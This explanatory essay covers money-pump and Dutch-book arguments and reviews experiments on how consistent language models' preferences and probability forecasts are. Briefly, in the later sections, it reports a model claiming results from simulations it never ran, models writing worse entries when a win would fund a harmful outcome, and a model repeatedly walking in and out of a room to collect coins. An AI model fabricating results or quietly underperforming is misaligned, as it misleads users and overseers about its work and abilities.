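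Each model compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. For each ladder and alternative, the researchers plotted how often the model chose each of the seven versions. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one, so the curve should never dip. On average, only 59.5 percent of the curves had no dips. When GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator, its curve dipped twice, once between the two happiest versions.

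When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average.

| Model | Curves with no dip, without reasoning | Curves with no dip, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
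| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Size mattered less than Mazeika and colleagues' result suggests, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

The other 40.5 percent of curves don't necessarily contain cycles. If a model chooses one version over the alligator 80 percent of the time and a better version 75 percent of the time, the curve dips, but the model still usually chooses either version over the alligator. This dip violates strong stochastic transitivity but not weak. The curve would show a cycle only if it dipped below 50 percent.

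Chance can also produce dips. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate coherence with a curve that rises from 10 to 90 percent. If a model had exactly those probabilities and gave 20 independent answers per version, its results would show at least one dip more than half the time. Chance probably explains fewer of the observed dips than this example suggests, because the researchers set the models to favor their most probable answer, and most models chose the option almost always or almost never.

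### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

Models that have only learned to predict text, before any fine-tuning, did best on one of these tests and worst on another. None of the five such Llama models violated transitivity in the benchmark by Song and colleagues. In the ladder study, the equivalent version of GLM-4.5 came last, with 10.1 percent of its curves free of dips. These are different models, but the tests also reward different behavior, as two careless choosers show:

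| | GARP with 25 budgets | Transitivity of choice frequencies | Ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | Almost always fails | Satisfies both conditions, apart from chance variation | Almost always fails |
| Always takes the first option | Passes | Satisfies both conditions | Passes |

Song and colleagues combined the choices from both orders of each pair of gambles, so a model that always took the first gamble would appear to choose each one exactly half the time. That pattern violates neither condition. They found few violations, which is consistent with models that have stable preferences, but also with models that have hardly any preferences.

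The ladder test can similarly give a high score to choices that don't respond to the quality of the options, because a flat curve never dips. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its choices rose detectably with quality in only 58 percent of comparisons, compared with 87 percent for the unrefined GLM-4.5. The researchers read GLM-4.5's probabilities directly, so even a tiny dip counted against it. A model that gives the same answer 20 times in a row produces many ties, which don't count as dips.

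The comparisons also differ in difficulty. Two versions of happiness differ in one respect, so a model only has to tell which is stronger. Comparing happiness with an alligator requires a common scale, which the model has to apply the same way in seven separate conversations. Mazeika and colleagues tested a fixed set of statements, so a utility function that fits those choices might not fit slightly different ones.

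### Whether next-word predictors must be inconsistent

Goldstein argues that no amount of training can remove such failures, because a language model picks its next word by how probable the word is, not by how good the option it names would be. Suppose a model's answers about three actions reflect these rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% |
| B, C, A | 20% |
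| C, A, B | 20% |
| C, B, A | 20% |

The model gives A a 60 percent probability against B, B 60 percent against C, and C 60 percent against A. If it always gives the most probable answer, its choices will form a cycle, and it will pay at every step of a money pump. The voting paradox has the same structure, with shares of voters instead of probabilities.

The argument has two main assumptions. The model's probabilities must respect the meaning of the questions, so that its answers to different questions reflect the same underlying rankings. The model must also be uncertain which ranking applies. Goldstein defends the second assumption by arguing that human text contains many opinions and that training penalizes a model for being too sure which one comes next.

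Uncertainty isn't enough to produce a cycle, however. Buchanan and Foster treat a model's word probabilities as if they came from a score for each option, with higher-scoring options more likely. Suppose A's score is one point above B's and B's is one point above C's. Under the standard formula, the model chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, B over C 73 percent of the time, and A over C 88 percent of the time. It is uncertain about every question, and a mixture of rankings can produce exactly these probabilities, but its most probable answers always follow the order A, B, C. Goldstein mentions models of this kind in a footnote and leaves them for later work.

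So the argument shows only that a next-word predictor can be inconsistent. If every combination of probabilities for the six possible rankings of three options were equally likely, a majority cycle would occur one time in 16. A model that compares 100 options has 161,700 sets of three, so it might well have a cycle somewhere, but an agent could trade for a long time without meeting it.

The experiments also suggest that models can have inconsistent preferences, but not that they must. Song and colleagues found one violation of weak stochastic transitivity in 300 tests, although their method would not detect violations in models that mostly followed the order of the options. Wasson and colleagues found cycles more often, but most of their sets of moral choices didn't fit any mixture of rankings, so Goldstein's first assumption often fails. Even then, models can be inconsistent. GPT-3.5 divided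 its points differently when the researchers reworded the prices, so its inconsistency can be shown without asking it to rank three options.

His argument is stronger for models that pick their answers at random according to the probabilities, as chatbots usually do. Like the switching agent, such a model can lose money on just two options, even if it chooses one of them 73 percent of the time.

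## Deciding whether anything was lost

A model that picks its answers at random can keep paying to swap between the same two options. Whether it has lost anything depends on whether it preferred to keep what it paid. A cycle in its choices isn't enough to show a loss. If the hosting provider had waived its fees, the agent would still have gone from plan A to C, to B and back to A, but it would have kept its $500.

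To show a loss, the agent has to establish that it has the same holdings as before, except for less of something it still wants, and that it gained nothing along the way to make up for this. The hosting agent may have gained something, because it switched once a month and so used plan C for a month and then plan B for a month. It prefers C to A, so the month on C was better than another month on A would have been. The month on B was worse, because it prefers A to B.

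The agent can ask whether it would have paid $60 for those two months as a package. If not, it lost money. If it had made all three switches in one afternoon, it would have had no good month to offset the fees, so we assume from here on that it switched that quickly.

### What a currency has to be

The payment in a money pump doesn't have to be money. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires only that the agent end up with a "souring" of what it had, meaning something that is certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. Time or storage space would do. But an agent that wants to add up its payments and weigh them against what it received needs a currency that meets three conditions:

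- The agent always prefers more of it, other things equal.
- Its value doesn't depend on which goods the agent holds.
- It keeps that value from the first trade to the last.

If the agent always prefers more money, whichever plan it holds, then plan A with $440 is worse than plan A with $500, and the agent has certainly lost something. It needs the other two conditions to say how large the loss was, or to compare plan A and $500 with a different plan and less money.

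A currency can fail the first condition by being part of the cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. She wants to limit her sugar, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. A trader can't charge her in sugar, because adding a lump to her cup turns it into another option in the cycle. If she swaps one lump for three, three for two, and two for one, she ends up with as much sugar as she started with. The trader has to charge her something else, such as a few cents per swap.

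Money can be part of a cycle too. Mr. S. prefers one step up in rank to $500 a year, but he prefers $1,000 a year to two steps, so no fixed price per step fits his choices. When he is back in his first job at his first salary, he can still tell that he has lost the bribes he paid, because his rank and salary are the same as before. The bribes have to be small, because paying several hundred dollars a year would change the salaries he is comparing, and he might choose differently.

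An agent's preferences could form a cycle even among sums of money. Suppose it prefers $500 to $480, $480 to $460, and $460 to $440, but prefers $440 to $500. If it starts with $500 and ends up with $440, it has lost nothing by its own standards, and it would have to look for a loss in something else.

The second condition fails if the provider charges its fees in support vouchers that work only on plan B. An agent on plan A that doesn't expect to use B again loses nothing by having fewer vouchers.

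The third condition fails for an agent that values its coins differently in the morning and the evening. Suppose a coin is worth 2 cents to the hosting agent in the morning, when its websites are busy, and 1 cent in the evening. It pays 20 coins for extra storage one evening and sells the storage back for 15 coins the next morning. Whether it lost anything depends on whether coins last overnight:

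| | What the agent gave up | What it received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins expire at midnight | 20 evening coins, worth 20 cents | 15 morning coins, worth 30 cents | Gain of 10 cents |
| Coins last | 20 coins it could have kept until morning, worth 40 cents | 15 morning coins, worth 30 cents | Loss of 10 cents |

If the coins expire, the agent should record evening coins and morning coins as different goods. If it gave both the same name, its log would show that it paid five coins for nothing.

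### An agent that never pays

The usual argument assumes that an agent with a strict preference will pay at least a little to satisfy it. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short online post, describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but won't pay any price to swap one for another it prefers. A trader could lower the price from a dollar to a cent, and then to a small chance of paying a dollar. But the trader needs a physical way to produce that chance, and nothing can produce arbitrarily small ones. So the agent might refuse every price that a trader could charge.

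A commenter proposed using a lottery ticket, so that the agent would pay $1 only if the ticket won, a chance of about one in a billion. The reply was that only the agent can say whether that is cheap enough. Either way, little is at stake, because a trader would have to make about a billion such trades to expect to gain $1.

The post also concedes that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between the three options. The difference is that the cyclic agent always makes the same choice from each pair and will go around the cycle as many times as it can for free.

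Trades usually take time, even when nobody charges for them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes this point about someone who pays a penny to swap pizza slices in a circle. Someone else now has the penny, but nobody gets back the time spent moving slices around. An agent that could have used that time for something else has lost something, even though its log shows no fee.

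### Paying for the ride

An agent might also pay because it enjoys trading, or because it cares about the path it takes as well as where it ends up. In *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online discussion, one participant suggested casinos as an example, since a habitual gambler wants to keep his money but also to make bets that lose money on average. Others replied that he is paying for excitement, much as a moviegoer pays to see a film. Another participant pointed out that this reply could excuse almost anything, because we can always say that the victim of a money pump enjoys being pumped.

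The same discussion contains a way to test the excuse. People who pay for an intangible benefit will also look for cheaper ways to get it. If the hosting agent enjoys switching plans, it should prefer a provider that charges $1 per switch to one that charges $20. It should also be willing to buy a full cycle in advance, paying $60 for three switches that return it to plan A. If it accepts every switch but refuses the package, the experience of switching isn't worth $60 to it. If it buys the package repeatedly, knowing what it will get, it has no more of a problem than someone who pays for any other experience they enjoy.

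Caring about the path also changes the options. The agent that buys the package prefers "a lap, then plan A with $440" to "plan A with $500 and no lap." These are different histories, so preferring one to the other doesn't create a cycle. But the agent needs independent evidence, such as the package test, that it values the path.

Real cases tend to mix a loss with a payment for something useful. One participant had heard of a man who would buy a new game console, realize that he couldn't pay his rent, and sell the console for much less than he had paid, then do it again a few months later. He ended each round with no console and less money, but he had been able to play in the meantime, so part of the money he lost was in effect a rental fee. To find his actual loss, we would subtract what it would have cost to rent a console for the same period. Even then, the cause may have been bad budgeting,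 as another participant suggested, rather than a cycle in his preferences.

### Less of everything

An agent can sometimes show that it lost something without having a stable currency at all. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of Alice, who trades fruit:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
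| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice ends up with three fewer apples and the same number of oranges. If she wants apples, she is worse off whatever an orange is worth. Decision theorists call her trades dominated because another option, not trading, would have left her with more of at least one resource and no less of any other. To check for this kind of loss, an agent has to record all its resources. If Alice recorded only her oranges, she would appear to have broken even.

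Suppose Alice had stopped one trade earlier, with two apples and two oranges. She would then have had six fewer apples than at the start and one more orange, which is a gain only if an orange is worth more than six apples to her. We can't tell from her trades whether it is. She showed that an orange was worth at least four apples to her, and perhaps more than six, when she gave eight apples for two oranges, but she later gave an orange for two apples, which implies it was worth at most two.

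If she tries every value she takes seriously, she might still be able to tell whether she has lost anything. If she is sure that an orange is worth between 2 and 4 apples, then what she started with was worth between 10 and 12 apples, and what she has now is worth between 6 and 10. Whatever an orange is worth within her range, she has lost the equivalent of 2 to 4 apples.

The hosting agent faces the same difficulty partway through its cycle. After two switches it has plan B and $460. It prefers plan A to plan B, so by direct comparison it has a worse plan and less money than when it started. But it considered each switch worth more than the $20 it paid, so its preferences also support the conclusion that it is better off. Once it returns to plan A, it has the same plan as at the start, and the only difference left to compare is the $60 it has spent.

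An agent that prefers more money to less must rank plan A with $500 above plan A with $440. This conflicts with the argument that plan A with $440 is better because all three switches were improvements. The agent has to give up either its preference for more money or the assumption that a series of improvements always leads to something better. If it is more confident that it wants more money than that its three comparisons of hosting plans are consistent, it should conclude that it has lost $60.

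### Two kinds of money pump

Purchases at changing prices raise a related problem, because the value of money may differ from one purchase to the next. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) distinguishes constrained money pumps, in which the trader is not allowed to lose money in any period, from unconstrained ones, in which the trader can lose money in one period to make more in another.

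In one of their examples, a shopper buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1. Later, when both cost $2, the shopper buys two units of each. In each period, a trader sells the shopper that period's bundle and buys the bundle from the other period:

| | Sells to the shopper | Buys | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period, $1 per unit | One of each, for $2 | Two of each, for $4 | −$2 |
| Second period, $2 per unit | Two of each, for $8 | One of each, for $4 | $4 |

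The trader makes $2 overall and has no goods left over, but this is not a constrained pump because the trader loses money in the first period. A record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when it allows no constrained pump. None is possible here, so these purchases satisfy GARP.

The purchases fail a stricter test called cyclical monotonicity. A record passes it if the buyer could not have saved money by buying the same bundles in a different order. In symbols, for every way of reassigning bundles to periods, with σ(*t*) as the new bundle for period *t*:

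sum over *t* of *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ ≤ sum over *t* of *p*ₜ·*x*σ(*t*)

The shopper spent $10 and could have had the same two bundles in the opposite order for $8.

A record passes this test exactly when there is a fixed utility function for which every purchase maximizes utility minus cost. The test therefore suits a buyer for whom a dollar is always worth the same. It is equivalent to requiring that Afriat's inequalities hold with the same λ, the value of an extra dollar, for every purchase, whereas GARP lets λ vary.

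The inequalities in the example can hold only if a dollar was worth at least twice as much to the shopper in the first period as in the second. General inflation could explain this, since both prices doubled and a dollar that buys half as much is worth half as much. Lanier and colleagues suggest that these may instead be festive goods, which people want more of at holiday time. An agent that passes GARP but fails the stricter test should therefore check whether prices in general or its own needs have changed before it concludes that its preferences are inconsistent.

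Lanier and colleagues also prove that the most an unconstrained trader could take equals the least the buyer must have overspent. To calculate this overspending, we assume the buyer could move money freely between periods, and we choose the utility function that makes the buyer look most efficient. The two amounts are also equal for the constrained trader if we instead assume the buyer couldn't spend more in any period than they actually did. The hosting agent should use the constrained figure if its budget is fixed each month.

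Both sums are quick to compute, unlike the average money pump index. They also measure what a trader would earn from the best combination of trades. In another example, four purchases form three cycles worth $4, $5 and $4. The $5 cycle shares one purchase with each of the others, so a trader who uses it can't use either of them. The trader earns the most, $8, by using the two $4 cycles.

### Safe without being consistent

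An agent can violate the standard consistency assumptions without being vulnerable to a money pump. Cubitt and Sugden's *On money pumps* (2001) formally defines invulnerability and shows that behavior can meet that definition while satisfying none of the assumptions. It also shows that such behavior can be "maximally opportunist," meaning roughly that the agent doesn't stay safe by passing up gains.

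Cubitt and Sugden have to add two more conditions to recover consistent behavior. Together with maximal opportunism, these imply that the agent's choices follow a ranking and obey the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, someone who would choose an option whether or not an event happened should choose it before finding out.

A cyclic agent could protect itself with a rule based on memory. Suppose the hosting agent refuses to pay for a plan if it once had that plan, or another it likes at least as much, along with at least as much money as it would have left. It starts with plan A and $500 and pays $20 for plan C. When the provider offers plan B, the agent refuses because it remembers having plan A and $500, and it prefers A to B. It keeps plan C and $480, which it prefers to what it had at the start.

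The agent's preferences are still cyclic. If three companies each asked it to choose between two plans, it would take C over A, B over C, and A over B. But nobody can lead it around the cycle as long as it keeps its record. The rule conflicts with decision-tree separability, because it lets an option that is no longer available affect the agent's choice. Someone who accepts that principle could call the agent irrational for violating it, but not for losing money.

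### What an AI system would mind losing

An AI system can be exploited in Omohundro's sense, by losing resources for nothing, even if it doesn't want those resources for their own sake. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 on training nurses in hygiene, which is expected to save 100 people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the training, he saves fewer lives than he could have with the same budget. Money works as a currency for him because he could have used every dollar to save lives elsewhere.

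The hosting agent spends a company's money in the same way, so the $60 it spends is a loss to the company whether or not the agent cares. To find a loss by the agent's own standards, we need evidence that it treats giving something up as bad. We might look for that evidence in a model's stated preferences about outcomes.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such outcomes motivate language models. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations for a competition. The researchers promised each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked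 either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promises.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the entry in italics | Clear effect, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| *High-ranked* or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| *Told to make a strong effort* or not | 76.8% | 25 |
| *Called "world-class"* or called "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The models wrote better when the prompt told them to, so they had room to improve. They might not have believed that the sponsor existed. But when Zhou and Ackerman promised to fund something harmful, the entries got worse: judges preferred them to entries written with no promise only 40.5 percent of the time. So the models didn't simply ignore promises. They may have been reacting to harmful requests as they were trained to, rather than weighing one outcome against another.

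These results show that a model's stated ranking may be a poor predictor of what it will work for. They don't show that the model would refuse to pay for the outcomes it ranks highly. A money pump requires only choices, and the models chose very consistently.

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) tested three Claude models using coins, which are closer to money. Each model explored a virtual building with four rooms of letters. One room had letters on topics the model had said it liked, and another had letters that criticized it. In some sessions, the model received 200 coins and had to pay 20 to enter the room with its favorite topics but 2 to enter the room with the critical letters. In others, it earned 2 coins for entering the room with its favorite topics and 20 for entering the room with the critical letters.

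| Model | Letters read when the favorite room cost more (favorite, criticism) | Letters read when criticism paid more (favorite, criticism) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

All three models read more letters in the favorite room even when it cost ten times as much to enter. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because coins weren't scarce. Visiting all four rooms once cost 42 coins, and a model could read as many letters as it liked after paying to enter. A model that understood the rules gave up very little by choosing the expensive room.

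The models often didn't understand the rules. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins, although it had plenty left and had been told its balance. Sonnet 4 didn't realize that it could stay in a room and keep reading, and in some sessions it paid repeatedly to enter its favorite room without reading anything. This left it with fewer coins and no more letters read, as in a loss by dominance. Whether this was a real loss depends on whether it had any use for the coins.

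When rooms paid coins, the models had nothing to buy with them. Sonnet 3.7 still kept walking in and out of the room with criticism, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. Opus 4 did something similar in three of its ten sessions, but in another it decided to resist the temptation and stopped in the hallway. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for or how many counted as a lot. Sonnet 3.7 may have wanted coins, or it may have treated them as a score because games usually work that way. A trader could take coins from such a model, but we couldn't tell from the record whether the model cared about losing them.

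A model may not value a currency at the worth stated in its prompt. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They added that people nevertheless prefer one of them, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure payment and a lottery with equal chances of paying 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

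Of the simulated participants, 37.5 percent took a sure payment of 10 coins in the popular currency but not in the other. When the payment was 5 coins, half of what the lottery would pay, 17 percent still did so. Yechiam and Tarabeih found a similar bias when they said only that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would make that choice if the two currencies were worth the same, so it isn't evidence of some unstated reason to prefer Tenits that might justify the bias.

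A model with this bias might give a trader 12 Tanas for 11 Tenits, when it could have had 12 Tenits at the official rate. It would be a Tenit worse off without having traded in a cycle. Because it prefers Tenits, it might also refuse to exchange them back at the official rate, and the trader then couldn't exploit it again with the same coins.

Before an agent relies on a currency to measure its losses, it can offer itself the same plan at two prices and see whether it always takes the cheaper one. It should repeat the test with different plans, with a high and a low balance, at the start and end of an episode, and in each currency it uses. If it sometimes takes the more expensive offer, it can't assume that a lower balance means it is worse off by its own standards.

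## Checking recorded betting prices for a sure loss

An agent that has checked its currency can use it to examine its bets. Some combinations of bets lose money whatever happens, and the agent can find them by comparing the prices it recorded, without waiting for the results. Losing a bet is little evidence that its preferences are inconsistent, because a good bet can turn out badly.

### Two tickets for $1.02

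Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. An agent's betting price for the event is the price at which it would either buy or sell the ticket. If the agent cares only about money and thinks the event has a 40 percent chance, its betting price is 40 cents.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes an agent that prices two tickets at 51 cents each. One pays $1 if a statement is true, and the other pays $1 if it is false. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.02. Exactly one will pay, so the agent gets $1 back and loses 2 cents. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the agent's own prices but together lose money whatever happens. At 49 cents each, the agent would also lose 2 cents, because the bookmaker could buy both tickets for 98 cents and collect $1.

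Prices are coherent if some probability distribution gives every event a probability equal to its price. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a finite list of prices allows no Dutch book exactly when the prices are coherent. If the prices match a probability distribution, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. No combination can therefore make money in every outcome. Conversely, if no distribution matches the prices, some combination of bets is certain to win.

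### Finding the best bets against the agent

To look for such a combination, the agent takes the side of someone betting against it:

1. List every possible outcome, in enough detail to settle all the events.
2. For each event *i* and outcome *j*, set *M*ᵢⱼ to 1 if the event happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Let *b*ᵢ be the number of tickets on event *i* that the trader buys from the agent at its price *p*ᵢ. A negative number means that the trader sells.
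4. Find the stakes *b*ᵢ that make the trader's worst result as good as possible, with no more than one ticket traded in total.

The trader's profit in outcome *j* is

Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ)

This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Without the limit on tickets, a trader with any sure profit could make that profit arbitrarily large. If the best guaranteed profit is zero, the prices are coherent. Andrews recommends this check for language models, with all the answers given in one role.

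Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the check to forecasts of stock returns. They measured each return in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. In one set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the next day's return would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. These events exclude each other, so the probability of a return between −1 and 1 should have been 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges and sell a third of a ticket on the wide one:

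| Trader's bet | Cash now | Later, if −1 to 0 | Later, if 0 to 1 | Later, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys ⅓ ticket on −1 to 0 | −0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys ⅓ ticket on 0 to 1 | −0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sells ⅓ ticket on −1 to 1 | +0.2722 | −0.3333 | −0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The later payments always cancel, so the trader keeps 0.01113 per unit staked.

That figure is also the distance from the model's prices to the nearest coherent ones, measured by the largest change to any single price. Raising the two lower prices by 0.01113 each and lowering the highest by the same amount would make the three prices coherent. No smaller adjustment would work, since the gap of 0.0334 must be split across three prices.

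To see why the two numbers agree, suppose some coherent list is within a distance *d* of the agent's prices. At the coherent prices, the trader's average profit would be zero. The agent's actual prices are better for the trader by at most *d* per ticket, and the trader deals in one ticket overall, so the average profit is at most *d*, and the guaranteed profit can't exceed the average. When *d* is the distance to the nearest coherent list, the minimax theorem shows that the trader can guarantee a profit of *d*. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) credits the result to earlier work from 2002 and 2015.

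The agent can learn from the distance how far it has to move its prices, but not which judgment was wrong. The model's price for the wide range might have been right, and its prices for both narrow ranges too low.

Listing the outcomes is the difficult step. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and each further event doubles the number. Dragonevskiy points out that checking a full list of prices is NP-complete, so it may take too long for a large record. An agent can check small groups of related events instead, but it may miss a problem that involves a larger group. For example, it might price $1 bets on three events at 40 cents each when at most one of the events can happen. Any two of these prices are coherent, but an agent that buys all three bets pays $1.20 and gets back at most $1.

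### Forecasts from fifteen models

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date in late 2025. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The models received the previous 60 daily returns and answered each question in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models a total of 365,100 questions, but 345,500 of these went to GPT-OSS-120B, which they also used for the additional experiments.

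GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model. The guaranteed profit against it averaged 0.002067 per unit staked and reached 0.01 on six of the 100 stock-days. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, could have lost 0.1994 per unit, almost a hundred times as much. Rounding can explain at most 0.00005.

Short, irrelevant notes from the person asking for the forecast made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect. Incoherence increased most with a note saying that the person felt optimistic and another saying that their gut feeling was a probability of around 70 percent. The second note probably increases incoherence because it appears with every question. If it pulls the model's answers toward 70 percent, it can raise the prices of both an event and its opposite.

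More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. They point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

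Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found a similar link on questions about news and politics. They used ten rules, one of which is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. Their measure of profit uses logarithms, so it gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. By this measure, pricing an event and its opposite at 0.89 and 0.01 is more than five times as bad as pricing them at 0.5 and 0.6, although each pair's total is 0.1 away from 1.

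An inconsistency counted as a failure if it was at least as bad as giving an event and its opposite probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. This threshold is lenient, since a trader could make 0.05 per unit staked from such a pair. The reasoning model o1-mini failed the rule about opposites on 58 percent of questions from forecasting websites and 52 percent of those based on news articles.

Violations of some rules predicted accuracy much better than violations of others. One rule requires the price of "P and Q" to equal the price of P times the price of Q given P. The correlation between violations of this rule and the Brier score was 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites, which a forecaster can satisfy by answering 50 percent to everything, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

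Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair a model's forecasts by asking it related questions and adjusting its answers to fit together. This made GPT-4o mini more consistent on the rules they targeted, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy. Moving incoherent prices to the nearest coherent ones, by squared distance, provably improves their total Brier score whatever happens, but the improvement can be much smaller than what an agent gains by knowing more about the event. For example, moving the prices of an event and its negation from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.55 reduces the total squared error by only 0.005. If the event happens, the total falls from 0.61 to 0.605, but the forecast for the event itself gets worse.

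### Asking everything at once

Models price events more coherently when related questions are asked together. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, the guaranteed profit fell almost to zero. Averaging five separate answers to each question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared forecasts that three models made in separate conversations with forecasts they made in a single one. It checked 30 sets of forecasts for Dutch books under three rules: a model should give the same event the same probability however it is worded, its probabilities should add up to 1, and it should never give a broader event a lower probability than a narrower one. In separate conversations, more than half the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost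 every model and rule. In a single conversation, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

An agent could therefore price related events together, store the list, and use it in every episode until new evidence arrives. It should also record how each question was worded. Dragonevskiy gives a reason wording could affect even a model that predicted its training text perfectly. If two writers disagree about a claim, and one usually writes formally and the other casually, the model might endorse the claim with 60 percent probability when asked formally and 40 percent when asked casually. A trader could then buy a ticket at the casual price, sell it at the formal one, and make 20 cents whether or not the claim is true.

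Neither answer is a mistake as a prediction of what each author would write. The model becomes exploitable when an agent uses both answers as its own prices for the same ticket. Dragonevskiy argues that more text of the same kind can't solve this, and proposes training models against a simulated trader. In his experiments, this training nearly eliminated the profit from opposites. But the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, also became almost certain of most of its answers, so some of its coherence came from overconfidence.

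### Prices from different days

A real record contains prices from many days, and new evidence can change them just as a change of taste can change a choice. Suppose the hosting agent pays 50 cents on Monday for a ticket that pays $1 if a provider has an outage that week. On Tuesday the provider replaces a faulty server, and the agent sells the ticket for 20 cents. It has lost 30 cents whether or not an outage follows. But a trader could not have planned these trades on Monday without knowing about the repair, and the agent was right to lower its price.

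The agent is at fault only if it could have foreseen the movement. Suppose it knows on Monday that the provider will publish an inspection report on Tuesday. It thinks a bad report is as likely as a good one, and it will price the outage ticket at 60 cents after a bad report and 20 cents after a good one. Its Monday price should be the average, 40 cents. If it pays 50, a trader can sell it the ticket, buy the ticket back on Tuesday, and make a side bet on the report:

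| Agent's trades | Bad report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the outage ticket for 50 cents and sells it back on Tuesday | +10 cents | −30 cents |
| Sells, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays 40 cents if the report is bad | −20 cents | +20 cents |
| Total | −10 cents | −10 cents |

Today's price should match the average of the prices the agent expects to have later. This requirement follows from a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen named Reflection. A single price change usually can't show a violation, because the record doesn't show how the price would have moved on other news. A long record can show one if, for example, the agent's tickets lose an average of 5 cents in the week after it buys them, over hundreds of purchases and unrelated events, because the agent could then have predicted the drop.

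The agent can also check whether it responded to the news correctly. If on Monday it priced "bad report and outage" at 30 cents and "bad report" at 50, it should price an outage at 30/50, or 60 cents, once it learns that the report is bad. This is Bayes' rule, and Filbry and colleagues tested whether language models follow it. The models tried to identify animals by asking yes-or-no questions and to classify invented proteins from experiments with known error rates.

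Models that answered without reasoning updated badly. By the end, they gave the correct answer, on average, a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner that chose its own questions did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner on the simpler protein problems. On a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run, but it matched the ideal reasoner once it could run code.

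### A couple with a joint account

The philosopher David Christensen argued in 1991 that an agent may be exploitable across time without being irrational. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* (Miller, 2022) describes Christensen's example of a husband and wife who share a bank account and disagree about the weather. Suppose the husband prices a ticket on rain at 30 cents and his wife prices it at 60. A bookmaker buys a ticket from him and sells one to her, so the account loses 30 cents whether or not it rains. Yet each spouse's prices are coherent, and reasonable people can disagree about the weather.

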